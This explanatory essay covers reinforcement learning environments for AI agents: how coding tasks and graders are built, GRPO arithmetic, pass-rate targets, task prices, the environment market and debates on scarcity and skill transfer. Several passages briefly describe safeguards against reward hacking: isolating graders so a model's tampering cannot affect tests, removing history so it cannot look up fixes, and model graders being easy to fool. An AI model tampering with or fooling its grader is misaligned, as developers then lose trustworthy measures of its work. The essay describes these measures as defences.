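# Reinforcement learning environments for AI agents: their importance as a training input, their realism, and the transfer of skills

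## How AI agents are trained in environments

A reinforcement learning environment is software in which an AI system can attempt a task and receive a score. Researchers have used board games, video games and simulated robots this way for decades. Since about 2024, AI companies have also built environments for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They want to turn these models into agents, which take many actions in a row (running a command, opening a file, clicking a button) to reach a goal someone has set. Such an environment might contain a copy of a real software project, or an imitation of a spreadsheet program or a shopping site. The model attempts a task there many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. In a review of the year 2025, excerpted in Willison (2025),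 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called training on automatically checkable rewards the "de facto new major stage" in making a language model.

### One task from start to finish

Much of the raw material for coding tasks comes from the public histories of software projects. For example, a user might report that a date library wrongly rejects 29 February, and a maintainer might fix the fault through a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) that also adds a test for leap days. SWE-bench, the benchmark that first defined the format, took its problem statements from past pull requests and commits and scored a model's changes by running unit tests, according to *Agent-RLVR* (2025).

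The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection turns a repository's history into tasks that a model can attempt. AI agents take the repository as it stood just before a maintainer's fix, work out which other packages it needs, and bundle everything into a container image, a saved software environment that engineers can start afresh any number of times. The agents also write the grader, the program that will score attempts. Reflection then runs the grader on the code with and without the fix. The grader must fail the old code and pass the fixed code ("fail-to-pass"), and tests that passed before the fix must still pass after it ("pass-to-pass"). The company also deletes the later history from the image so that the model can't look up the fix.

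The model then gets an instruction to fix the error that 29 February raises. It works through a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, memory and instructions. The model writes a command that searches the code for the word "leap". The harness runs the command inside the container and adds the output to the model's input, and the model writes its next command. It opens a file, changes a line, runs the existing tests, gets an error and changes the line again. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, a paper on a model from the chip company NVIDIA, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 200 of these turns per attempt, using the publicly available harness OpenHands.

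When the model stops, its edits go to the grader. Reflection runs the grader in a separate container so that tampering with the model's container cannot affect the tests. If the leap-day test passes and nothing else has broken, the score is 1. Otherwise it is 0, even if the fix is nearly correct.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from first action to score. Reflection's median rollout took about 12 minutes, but roughly 2% ran for over an hour, and about one training step in five included a rollout of more than six hours. Waiting for the slow rollouts would leave expensive chips idle, so the company's system keeps updating the model while they finish. The system completed more than 100 million rollouts over four weeks.

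People use the words "environment" and "task" in different ways. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, use "environment" for the actions open to the model and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. A task within that environment consists of an instruction, a starting state and a grader. In the earlier example, the container and its tools are the environment, and the leap-day complaint with its hidden test is the task. Barber and Denain note that in traditional reinforcement learning, the environment also includes the reward and the range of starting states, and a "task" is a single starting state. Hanchung Lee's *The Training Grounds* (2026) includes the tasks, the harness and the reward function in the environment. Some coding engineers call a single container with one task an environment,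 whereas one imitation spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks. A company that reports training on ten thousand environments could therefore mean several different things.

### How a score changes the model

A widely used method for turning scores into an update is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. ("Policy" is the field's word for whatever determines an agent's next action, in this case the model itself.) GRPO amounts to grading on a curve. The model attempts the same task many times, and each rollout's score counts only by comparison with the rest of its group:

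advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

An older method, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate an attempt's expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

Suppose the model makes 64 attempts at the leap-day bug and two of them succeed. (Yang and colleagues used groups of this size, with 16 tasks at a time.) The mean score is 2/64, or 0.031. The standard deviation of two ones and sixty-two zeros is √(0.031 × 0.969), or 0.174. Each success then has an advantage of (1 − 0.031) ÷ 0.174, about +5.6, and each failure has (0 − 0.031) ÷ 0.174, about −0.18. The update raises the probability of the tokens (word fragments) that the model wrote in the two successful rollouts, with a weight of 5.6, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the sixty-two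 failures, with a weight of 0.18. The same arithmetic for other results looks like this:

| Successes out of 64 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.174 | +5.57 | −0.18 |
| 32 | 0.500 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 45 | 0.703 | 0.457 | +0.65 | −1.54 |
| 62 | 0.969 | 0.174 | +0.18 | −5.57 |
| 64 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

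When every rollout gets the same score, each score equals the mean, so GRPO sets every advantage to zero. The model then learns nothing from 64 attempts that took as much compute as any others.

In its basic form, the method is crude because it gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If the model read three irrelevant files before it found and fixed a bug, the update reinforces the irrelevant reading as well. Plenty of failed rollouts will have begun sensibly, and the update makes those beginnings slightly less likely. Training on many rollouts compensates for this, because steps that appear in both successes and failures are reinforced in some updates and discouraged in others, so the steps that made a difference should stand out. Even so, each rollout gets only one advantage value, and a rollout in the NVIDIA run could extend to 256,000 tokens.

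(The original formula has two further parts, a cap on how much one update can change the probability of a token and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Yang and colleagues dropped the penalty and made only one update per batch of fresh rollouts.)

Researchers disagree about the division by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that it biases training by weighting tasks unequally, and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits it. The two successes in the example would then have an advantage of +0.97 each and the failures −0.03. A later analysis, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), calculates that GRPO weights a small improvement in a task's pass rate p (the share of the model's rollouts that succeed) by 1/√(p(1−p)). This weight is 2 for a task that the model passes half the time, and 5.7 for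 the leap-day task, which it passes two times in 64. Dr. GRPO gives a gain of one percentage point the same weight at any pass rate. Under GRPO, tasks that the model passes half the time still give it the largest total push, because that push is proportional to √(p(1−p)). At two in 64, the push is about a third as large.

### Why builders aim for particular pass rates

People who build tasks for a living talk about pass rates constantly, and the arithmetic above is the reason. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, a study from the Chinese technology company Baidu, give the chance that a group of N rollouts contains at least one success and at least one failure:

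1 − (1−p)^N − p^N

A group of eight rollouts has a 99% chance of being useful if the pass rate is 50%, but only a 15% chance if it is 2%, so most of the computing on a task with the lower rate is wasted. Larger groups raise the chance at a 2% pass rate to 73% with 64 rollouts and 92% with 128. This fits Barber and Denain's interviews, in which several people wanted a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

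Training teams deal with groups that give no usable signal in various ways. *DAPO* (2025) introduced sampling extra tasks and discarding any that the model always passes or always fails, until the batch is full. Other teams filter tasks before training. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) describes trying each question 16 times, except those in its web-search set, and keeping the ones solved between one and 15 times. Yang and colleagues also made 16 attempts per task, then dropped every task that the model always solved and a random 90% of those it never solved. *DRIFT* (2026) applies full-strength updates only to tasks with pass rates between 20% and 80%, a range in which at least 83.2% of groups give a usable signal.

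Zhu and colleagues went further and steered the pass rate during training. When only one or two of eight attempts succeeded, their system started new attempts from partway through a successful one, and when six or seven succeeded, it started them from partway through a failed one. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of the coding tasks, a 14-billion-parameter model reached the ordinary method's best score in half the time, and a 32-billion-parameter model did so about 1.5 times as fast. The smaller model's peak score rose only from 27.4% to 29.5%, so the gain was mostly in speed.

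Even if a 50% pass rate is best, builders ask for tasks that the model almost never solves. I think they would say this is mainly because the pass rate changes during training.

A task's pass rate depends on the model attempting it and rises with training. Of the competitive programming problems in Reflection's pool, the model could reliably solve about 10% at the start of training and about 70% at the end. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since the model becomes able to solve the impossible ones later, and retiring a task when its pass rate reaches about 70%. The formula does not require retiring tasks at that point, because 94% of groups of eight attempts would still contain both successes and failures. The likelier reason is efficiency, since the model has little left to learn from a task it usually solves.

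A pass rate of zero may also mean that the task is broken. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes tasks that look hard only because the model cannot reach a website, the memory limit is too tight, or the question has no answer. Other tasks look easy because the answer has leaked into the prompt. Reflection began with several million candidate tasks and kept nearly one million after filtering for quality and difficulty.

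### What the earlier stages supply

A model that never succeeds gets no signal from GRPO, so it must first learn to succeed occasionally, normally through two earlier training stages.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of mostly human-made text, 23.8 trillion tokens of it for Reflection's Beam. The training signal is dense because the text contains the right answer at every position. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate chosen examples of good work, which also provide a right answer for every token but are far fewer. Reflection kept this stage short and used it mostly to teach the format of conversations and tool calls, along with some habits of reasoning. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and supplies only a score, with no example of what the model should have done, but it allows the model to find solutions that nobody wrote down.

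Many companies also tune their models on human preferences, using a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training on small budgets, writes that fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards teaches judgment.

The order is a convention, and developers vary it. The Chinese company DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning for an experimental model, R1-Zero, and applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this worked well on problems with checkable answers, but the model's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For its released R1 model, DeepSeek first fine-tuned on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning, another round of fine-tuning and a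 second round of reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues ran a series of reinforcement learning stages after fine-tuning, starting with following instructions and finishing with software engineering. They chose the order to limit how much each stage undid the gains from the others.

### From mathematics problems to office software

The current wave started with OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, which learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. R1-Zero showed that the training setup could be simple. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a basic program compared the final result with the known one or ran the code against test cases. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. This training barely needed an environment, since a model can solve most mathematics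 problems without tools.

Work on whole software projects did need one, and it needed many copies running at once. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, mentions that the developers of Qwen3-Coder, a Chinese coding model, trained it across 20,000 environments in parallel. Barber and Denain's interviewees described the next step as office work, meaning tasks such as filing an expense report or updating customer records. (Many of these interviewees sell environments, so their forecasts of demand are also sales forecasts.) Among the examples that Barber and Denain give are:

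- a copy of Airbnb, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for given dates, and the grader checks the answer;
- a copy of a Bloomberg terminal, the data service that financial traders use, where the model has to work out five-year growth rates for a list of companies;
- a copy of Excel, where the model has to build a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares it with a reference solution.

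All three have a right answer, but a great deal of office work does not. Reflection built tasks for Beam in which the model receives a manager's request and some source documents and has to produce a finished report, spreadsheet or presentation. Unit tests can't measure the quality of a report, so each task comes with a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria. A second model opens the files, checks the calculations and sources, and marks each criterion. The score is 1 if the total clears a threshold and 0 otherwise, so GRPO can proceed as before. DeepSeek had refused to let models grade R1-Zero's reasoning because it had found such graders too easy to fool. Reflection accepted that risk and added further checks around the grader.

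Developers also change tasks to suit the grader. Reflection turned questions from online science forums into training tasks by rewriting requests for a derivation or an explanation as questions with a short answer. For example, "derive the moment of inertia of a uniform disk" became a question about what that moment of inertia is. The physics is the same, but the model is no longer rewarded for writing out a convincing derivation.

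Tasks are getting longer too. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that interest is growing in jobs that run from start to finish across several programs, and in conversations where the user supplies information bit by bit. Reflection trained one version of its model on tasks that offered an average of about 62 tools. In more than half of them, a simulated user answered the model's questions, and these conversations averaged about 13 turns and 30 tool calls.

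### Practice, tests and examples to imitate

Environments are used mainly for reinforcement learning, but the same container, instruction and grader can serve as a benchmark if developers record the score without updating the model. An employee of one startup told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. A model's score on a test question is no longer reliable once the model has trained on that question, so Reflection compared its training tasks with its evaluation tasks and excluded close matches. Its method compares strings of characters, however, and can miss a paraphrase.

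An environment can also produce examples for supervised fine-tuning. A capable model attempts the tasks, the grader picks out the successes, and another model (or a later version of the same one) learns to imitate them. SWE-Gym, an early collection of coding environments, was used for this kind of training, and Reflection used an earlier version of Beam to generate the examples for Beam's fine-tuning stage. Imitation needs only one good rollout per task, whereas GRPO needs a mixture of good and bad ones and a grader reliable enough to tell them apart. Imitation is also easier to set up, and one founder said that labs behind the frontier tend to prefer it for that reason.

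### Importance, transfer and fidelity

Disputes about environments often mix up three questions. The first, importance, is whether the supply of good environments and tasks now limits progress more than the supply of human-written data does. The second, transfer, is whether a model that has practised on date libraries and imitation spreadsheets also improves at kinds of work absent from its training. The third, fidelity, is how closely and in which respects an environment has to match deployment, the use of the finished model by real people on real systems.

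Answering one of the questions about environments' importance, their realism, and the transfer of skills does not settle the others. If skills transfer poorly, environments become more important because every occupation needs its own, but if skills transfer well, a moderate number of varied environments might be enough, and the shortage would ease. Realistic environments also don't necessarily teach transferable skills. A perfect copy of Excel could teach a model only to use Excel, while a crude environment could teach a habit that is useful everywhere, such as running the tests before declaring a job finished.

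## The view that environments are now the scarce input

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked whether a shortage of suitable environments might delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Ngo set out two hypotheses. Under the easy paths hypothesis, a general intelligence would far outperform a narrow one in many environments, and ordinary training, which improves a model in small steps, would be enough to produce general intelligence. Under the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare. Most training would leave a model with only narrow skills, and researchers would have to discover which special features of an environment, perhaps competition with other agents or very realistic simulation, lead to general intelligence.

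Ngo took the hard paths hypothesis seriously because of the field's record with games. Researchers had expected chess, Go and StarCraft to require general intelligence, but each time the result was a program that could play only one game. Human evolution is at most weak evidence against the hypothesis. It did produce general intelligence in surroundings that nobody designed, but any species able to ask how common such surroundings are must have evolved in them, even if they are rare.

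The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that environments weren't a bottleneck. No one had failed at Go because they lacked a simulator. Agents still struggled with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, and a few hundred more Atari games would not have helped them. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had not finished one pass through its training text. Gwern asked, with evident disbelief, whether researchers would one day be "drowning in so many GPUs and petaflops" that their main problem would be thinking up hard enough tasks. Ngo granted that his claim was much weaker for 2020 and said his essay was about the coming decades.

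Something close to Gwern's scenario has since come about. Most agents in 2020 learned from scratch, so if they couldn't solve a game, more play didn't help. A pretrained language model occasionally succeeds at a wide range of tasks, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes. But once the model reliably solves a task, that task is of little further use for training, as happened with most of Reflection's competitive programming problems by the end of training.

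Companies have also moved a lot of effort to this stage. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so about 18 months of gains came from later training alone. Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but people have to construct most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch.

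### The case for scarcity

Mechanize, a San Francisco startup that sells training environments for coding agents, states the view most bluntly. Its founders, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), write in *Sweatshop data is over* that good environments are "the bottleneck" and that AI progress now lacks the knowledge in experts' heads. The essay, like the two discussed below, ends with a job advertisement for engineers.

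Their case begins with the finite supply of useful human writing, a great deal of which companies have already used for training. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens and Reflection's Beam on 23.8 trillion, roughly eighty times as many. Another eightyfold increase would take nearly two quadrillion tokens, and it's hard to see where that much human writing would come from. Besiroglu and colleagues add that pretraining is already saturating, and cite GPT-4.5, which struck them as a smaller leap than GPT-4 had been. But this is an impression of one model, and Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google were still getting significant gains from larger pretraining runs. The evidence that a shortage of text will limit progress is stronger than the evidence that it already has.

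The point about imitation seems stronger. Text mostly records finished work. A public repository contains the configuration that a team settled on, and seldom the one that took the site down the night before. Besiroglu and colleagues use the example of an infrastructure engineer, who has to build systems that keep running when parts fail, cope with growing demand and resist attack. Code can look right in all these respects and still fall over. A recorded example also covers only one sequence of actions, as *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a 2026 review, points out. An agent that types a slightly different command from the expert's may find itself in a situation that the recording never reached, whereas an environment will respond to whatever the agent does. (How much of an agent's skill pretraining has already supplied is a matter for experiment, and the experiments conflict.)

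Poor environments also waste compute, because a model learns nothing from tasks that are broken, too easy or too hard. A carelessly designed grader is worse, because it rewards the wrong behavior.

Besiroglu and colleagues illustrate the importance of training material by comparing GPT-3 with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google's DeepMind. AlphaGo Zero used more computing than GPT-3 but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and code. The comparison shows that broad training material beats narrow material, but it is an awkward example for a company that sells environments. The broad material was human writing, while AlphaGo Zero learned in a perfect environment, with exact rules and an infallible grader.

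### Six thousand years of practice

Mechanize has published two calculations that put numbers on the shortage. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, estimate how much practice a model would need if a company spent as much computing on reinforcement learning as the largest pretraining runs use. The steps are as follows:

1. DeepSeek-R1 trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. If a person needs five minutes for each, they add up to 3 million minutes, or about six years of work without sleep.
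2. R1's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A run on the scale of frontier pretraining would use about 6 × 10²⁶, a thousand times as many.
3. A thousand times as much computing calls for a thousand times as much practice, so about 6,000 years. Barnett and colleagues consider 10,000 years the right order of magnitude.

Six thousand years is about 50 million hours, which could be 600 million five-minute problems or about six million tasks that each take a person a full working day.

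The third step is the doubtful one. The computing that a run uses is roughly a product:

computing = hours of task time × tokens per hour of task time × rollouts per task × passes through the tasks × computing per token

The calculation scales up the first factor and holds the rest fixed. Barnett and colleagues admit that they have little data on future rollouts and passes. They don't discuss the last factor, but a larger model does more arithmetic per token, so the same budget covers fewer tasks. If a company made four times as many rollouts per task as DeepSeek did, with a model that does three times as much arithmetic per token, the 6,000 years would shrink to 500.

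The starting figure is questionable too. DeepSeek's paper reports about 600,000 reasoning examples collected for a round of supervised fine-tuning, not 600,000 problems used in reinforcement learning. If the reinforcement learning used fewer problems, each one used more computing than Mechanize assumes, and the requirement falls in proportion.

So the estimate could easily be ten times too high. But even 600 years of varied, checkable work is a lot to assemble, and a company that multiplies its computing power by a thousand must either find many more tasks or repeat the old ones until its models stop learning from them. Barnett and colleagues hoped to get enough tasks from existing software by having models rebuild programs to match the originals.

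### What one task is worth

Two months later the founders approached the shortage from the side of price. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, ask how much a lab should pay for a task, given what it will spend on training with that task. They take the price at which xAI sold output from its Grok 4 model, $15 per million tokens, as the value of the computing, since a company that uses its chips for training gives up the chance to sell that capacity to customers. They report that rollouts on frontier tasks already averaged around 100,000 tokens in August 2025, and that lengths were growing about fivefold a year, which gives 500,000 tokens a year later. Then:

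- one rollout costs 500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $7.50;
- a group of 64 rollouts costs $480;
- five uses of the task, across research runs and final training, cost $2,400.

Every number in the chain could reasonably be different, and the result moves with each of them:

| Assumption | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $480 | $2,400 |
| 100,000 tokens per rollout | $96 | $480 |
| 16 rollouts per task | $120 | $600 |
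| 128 rollouts per task | $960 | $4,800 |
| $5 per million tokens | $160 | $800 |

Erdil and colleagues attribute the group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, but R1-Zero's training used 16 answers per question. NVIDIA did use 64, and some of the people Barber and Denain interviewed think in terms of 128. The token price is probably too high, because it includes xAI's profit margin and is the price of text that the model writes. Much of an agent's transcript is text that it reads, such as files and error messages, for which companies usually charge less. However, the calculation leaves out the cost of updating the model and running the containers.

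A separate estimate comes from Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) for the AI safety organisation of that name. Greenblatt guessed at $0.10 to $1 for a long rollout and 100 to 1,000 rollouts per task, which makes $10 to $1,000. Mechanize's $480 for a single run falls inside that range, although its cost per rollout is far higher. (Barber and Denain also mention $2,400, but they took the figure from Mechanize.)

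The inference from computing costs to task prices is even weaker. Erdil and colleagues argue that data and computing are complements, so that skimping on one wastes the other, and that a lab spending $2,400 on computing would be foolish to spend only $100 on the task. This seems right, and Greenblatt also thinks it reasonable to spend within the same order of magnitude on both, but the argument doesn't establish what a task should cost. The right split depends on how much better a model gets when a task costs $2,000 to make instead of $500, and Mechanize gives no measurement of this. A lab can also reduce waste in other ways, such as testing tasks cheaply beforehand and dropping the bad ones.

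The two calculations are also hard to reconcile. At $2,400 each, six million day-long tasks would cost about $15 billion, and 600 million five-minute problems would cost $1.4 trillion. If each task took a person a month, about 300,000 tasks would be enough, but 500,000 tokens and $2,400 both look too low for a task of that length. Mechanize called for enormous volume in its June essay and careful handiwork in its August essay, and a lab could afford both only if the handiwork became much cheaper.

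### What the labs pay

In August 2025 Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year, labs would be spending "a few thousand dollars per task" on their flagship models. When Barber and Denain asked about prices early in 2026, several people put the usual range at $200 to $2,000. One founder called $20,000 "rare but possible", and such prices came up for especially complex software engineering. Tasks were expensive, as predicted, but about half a year before the predicted date, the predicted figure was still at or just above the top of the usual range.

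A single price per task doesn't show how much a supplier earns or a buyer spends in total. Two founders said that a buyer pays four to five times as much for exclusive use, so a supplier might earn more from a $500 task that it sells to five labs than from a $2,000 task that it sells to one. The environment costs extra. A copy of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, and Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. Spread over 200 tasks, those prices would add $100 or $1,500 to the cost of each task.

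Reports from later in 2026 give figures for whole companies, and these have grown very quickly:

- Halluminate, a nine-person startup that builds environments for financial work, raised $30 million in October. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, that annualized revenue had passed the mid-eight figures and that four of the top five closed-model labs in the US were paying customers. That would be roughly $5 million per employee.
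- Snorkel AI, which sells datasets as well as environments, went from about $20 million in annualized revenue to more than $350 million in a year, according to 中财网's *AI训练数据需求井喷 Snorkel AI估值3倍飙升至35亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Investors valued it at $3.5 billion in September.
- Google negotiated a deal worth about $1.5 billion with Mechanize itself. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) describes the plan as a non-exclusive license to the technology together with the hiring of some of its staff. Mechanize had about 35 people at the time, as Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, reported. By September Google had completed the deal and Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which cites Business Insider.

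Smaller suppliers have also raised money. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million to train reliable AI agents (Dina, 2026), and Plato raised $16 million to build fake offices (Stanciuc, 2026). Deeptune raised $43 million in March and agreed four months later to sell itself to Mercor, a larger data company, according to Shao. Scale AI, an older data supplier, wrote in February that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved reinforcement learning environments.

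Demand for environments from labs is clearly strong, but it is less clear that environments are scarce, because new suppliers keep appearing. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 in January, most of them with fewer than 20 employees. They believe that Anthropic deliberately buys from many small vendors to turn environments into a commodity and push prices down, which would make little sense if only a few firms could make them. The shortage seems to be of good environments. A researcher at one lab complained to Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that suppliers let a model code a copy of a website and barely check it. Google's deal with Mechanize is also consistent with this, because Google paid a very high price per person for a team but accepted a license that lets Mechanize sell the same technology to others.

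### Environments that models build

If good environments are scarce because skilled people must make them, then models that can make them would end the scarcity. They already do much of the work for software tasks. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes a procedure that most of the published systems share. One of its examples, a web server that won't start, shows how it goes:

1. A model surveys some source material, such as code repositories or the manuals of software tools, and picks a skill to practise, in this case repairing servers.
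2. It sets up a server that works, then breaks it, perhaps by changing the permissions on a file. It writes an instruction asking the agent to get the site running again.
3. It writes the files that define the container and tries to build it. If the build fails, it reads the error, changes the files and tries again, and it abandons the task after a set number of failures. In a system called AgentWorldModel, more than 85% of environments built at the first attempt.
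4. It writes the grader. Here the server's original health check will do, because the agent has succeeded if the site responds. A further check confirms that the server really is broken at the start.
5. A strong model attempts the task 16 times. The developers of a system called Endless Terminals drop every task that it never solves, which removes about half of those that survived the build.
6. After a round of training, a model looks at where the agent still fails and writes more tasks of that kind. In GenEnv, the task-writing model is itself trained, and earns a reward for tasks that the agent solves about half the time.

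For office work, AgentScaler starts from more than 30,000 programming interfaces, the commands by which programs call on one another. It links two whenever the output of one can serve as input to the other, and a random walk along the links gives a plausible chain of actions: look up a customer, find the order, issue the refund. The grader compares the final state of a database with the state it should be in. (Other developers do without working software and have a language model play the part of the environment.)

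Tasks drawn from real software history are more lifelike, but few candidates are usable. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automatic pipeline that started from 450,000 pull requests and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, under 5%. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on a similar number, 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. SWE-smith avoids the low yield by planting bugs in working code, often hundreds per project. It asks a model to introduce subtle errors, flips conditions automatically, reverses old fixes, or combines small bugs into a larger one. It keeps only the bugs that make an existing test fail.

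A builder who makes a task by planting a fault in a working version knows that a solution exists, even if no current model can find it. Most other tasks lack that guarantee. When a model fails all 16 attempts at one of them, the task might be hard and valuable or it might be impossible, and an automatic filter discards it either way. Barber and Denain quote a founder who would trust such a task only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer. So outside fault repair, automatic construction is weakest for tasks at the limit of what models can do, which are the ones a leading lab most needs.

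Adding environments also brings diminishing returns. AgentWorldModel and another system, Agent-World, both improved steeply with the first additional environments and then leveled off. Legal memos and sales presentations also have no health check to reuse. According to 中财网, Snorkel has experts design the scenarios and scoring criteria, while AI models do much of the quality control.

Greenblatt wrote in 2025 that AIs would struggle to build high-quality environments mostly on their own, and guessed that it might take around three years before they could. Reflection's agents have since prepared containers and written graders for repository tasks on a very large scale, so for ordinary coding this happened sooner than Greenblatt guessed. Moderately difficult software tasks are becoming easy to produce, and the scarcity view now holds only for very hard tasks and for reliable graders of work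 that no program can check.

### Is the shortage already part of the trend?

In an essay published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt doubts that AI abilities will jump once labs replace their "crappy" environments with good ones, as some people expected. Greenblatt argues that labs were already improving their environments in 2024 and 2025, and that this probably drove a substantial part of the progress in those years. Trends in AI look smooth because they combine many hard-won advances, each of which feels enormous to the people working on it. Better environments are one of these advances, and without them the trend would have slowed.

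One reply is that most of the benefit is still to come, because labs only recently began to take environments seriously. Greenblatt answered that the extra effort had to come from some other project that was probably almost as useful. Progress would speed up only if environments were a much better use of resources than whatever they displaced, and Greenblatt saw no public evidence of that. Greenblatt also did not expect a sudden takeoff when models learn to build environments, because models would help people build mediocre ones long before they could build excellent ones alone.

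This is a good argument against Mechanize's prediction of a "GPT-3 moment" for reinforcement learning, but a weaker one against the claim that environments are scarce. An input can limit progress to its present pace even if progress is not about to speed up, and Greenblatt expects environment quality to matter a great deal, though probably not more than anything else. Growth in the supply of chips is also already part of the trend, and nobody concludes from this that chips are plentiful.

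### The bill for computing

A bigger problem for the scarcity view is that labs spend far less on environments than on computing. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with the $19 billion they expected OpenAI to spend on computing for research and development in 2026, and conclude that spending on computing will far exceed spending on environments, even allowing for Anthropic's smaller size. The comparison is rough, since the $19 billion presumably also covers pretraining and abandoned experiments. Still, if environments were limiting progress, one would expect labs to shift money towards them until the gap narrowed.

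Defenders can answer that money isn't the constraint. By Greenblatt's arithmetic, $1 billion would pay for a million environments at $1,000 each, or 100,000 at $10,000. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that experts were fairly easy to find, but that it was hard to manage them, keep them motivated and check that they hadn't simply asked a chatbot. One founder said that the only limit on the company's revenue growth was the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality. Founders have an interest in saying so, because the alternative explanation is that customers don't want more. But a researcher at a neolab (a newer, smaller model developer), speaking as a buyer, described the same difficulty. If this is right, environments can remain scarce despite low spending until enough competent supervisors have been trained.

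### The people inside the environment

Environments still appear to depend on human data. A coding task contains a maintainer's fix and tests. For professional work, Kourabi and Patel describe contractors who design the task, write out the expected solution and specify how to score it. In August 2026 Halluminate published a benchmark of 88 tasks from company acquisitions, which deal professionals wrote and reviewed using anonymized transactions. They needed to know how such deals go wrong to write tasks like the one that gave the agent 160 files, 21 emails and notes from four meetings, and asked it to revise a contract to match the latest instructions while leaving the agreed parts alone.

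Mechanize would agree, since it has named experts' tacit knowledge as the bottleneck. An environment lets a model learn more from an expert's time. An expert who spends an hour writing an example answer gives the model one answer to imitate, but a grader built in the same time can score thousands of attempts, including some that succeed in ways the expert hadn't thought of.

The return on an environment shrinks as models improve. Wu told Shao that Halluminate's environments must roughly double in complexity every six to eight months to stay useful to frontier labs, with longer tasks, harder reasoning and more files. But the tasks stop being useful sooner than the settings they run in. Labs reuse the website copies they have bought when they train later models, and a copy of a travel site can hold harder bookings than the ones it started with.

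## The view that many varied environments produce general ability

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doesn't expect models to need separate practice for every occupation. Amodei made the case in February 2026, in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel had asked why companies were paying to teach models how to use Slack if models would soon be able to learn such things on the fly. Amodei replied that Anthropic builds environments for the same reason that it collects text. A lab doesn't add a document to its pretraining data because it needs the model to know that document, and it doesn't add an environment because it needs that particular skill. It wants a large and varied sample from which the model will generalise. (Anthropic sells models and buys environments, and one of the episode's sponsors,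 Labelbox, sells environments.)

### From fan fiction to the web

Amodei argues by analogy with the history of pretraining. As he recalls, OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from about a billion words of literary text, much of it fan fiction. Getting better at predicting that text didn't help much with other tasks. GPT-2 learned from a broad collection of web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, and it began to do things nobody had trained it to do. Given a list of houses with their sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, which amounts to a crude linear regression.

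Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is partway through the same change. Training on competition mathematics was as narrow as training on fan fiction, and he expects models to generalise more as training spreads to other kinds of task. On this view, an imitation of Excel is useful for training even if no customer ever uses Excel. The model practises finding its way around an unfamiliar program, checking results and undoing mistakes, and it can practise the same skills in hundreds of other programs with different menus.

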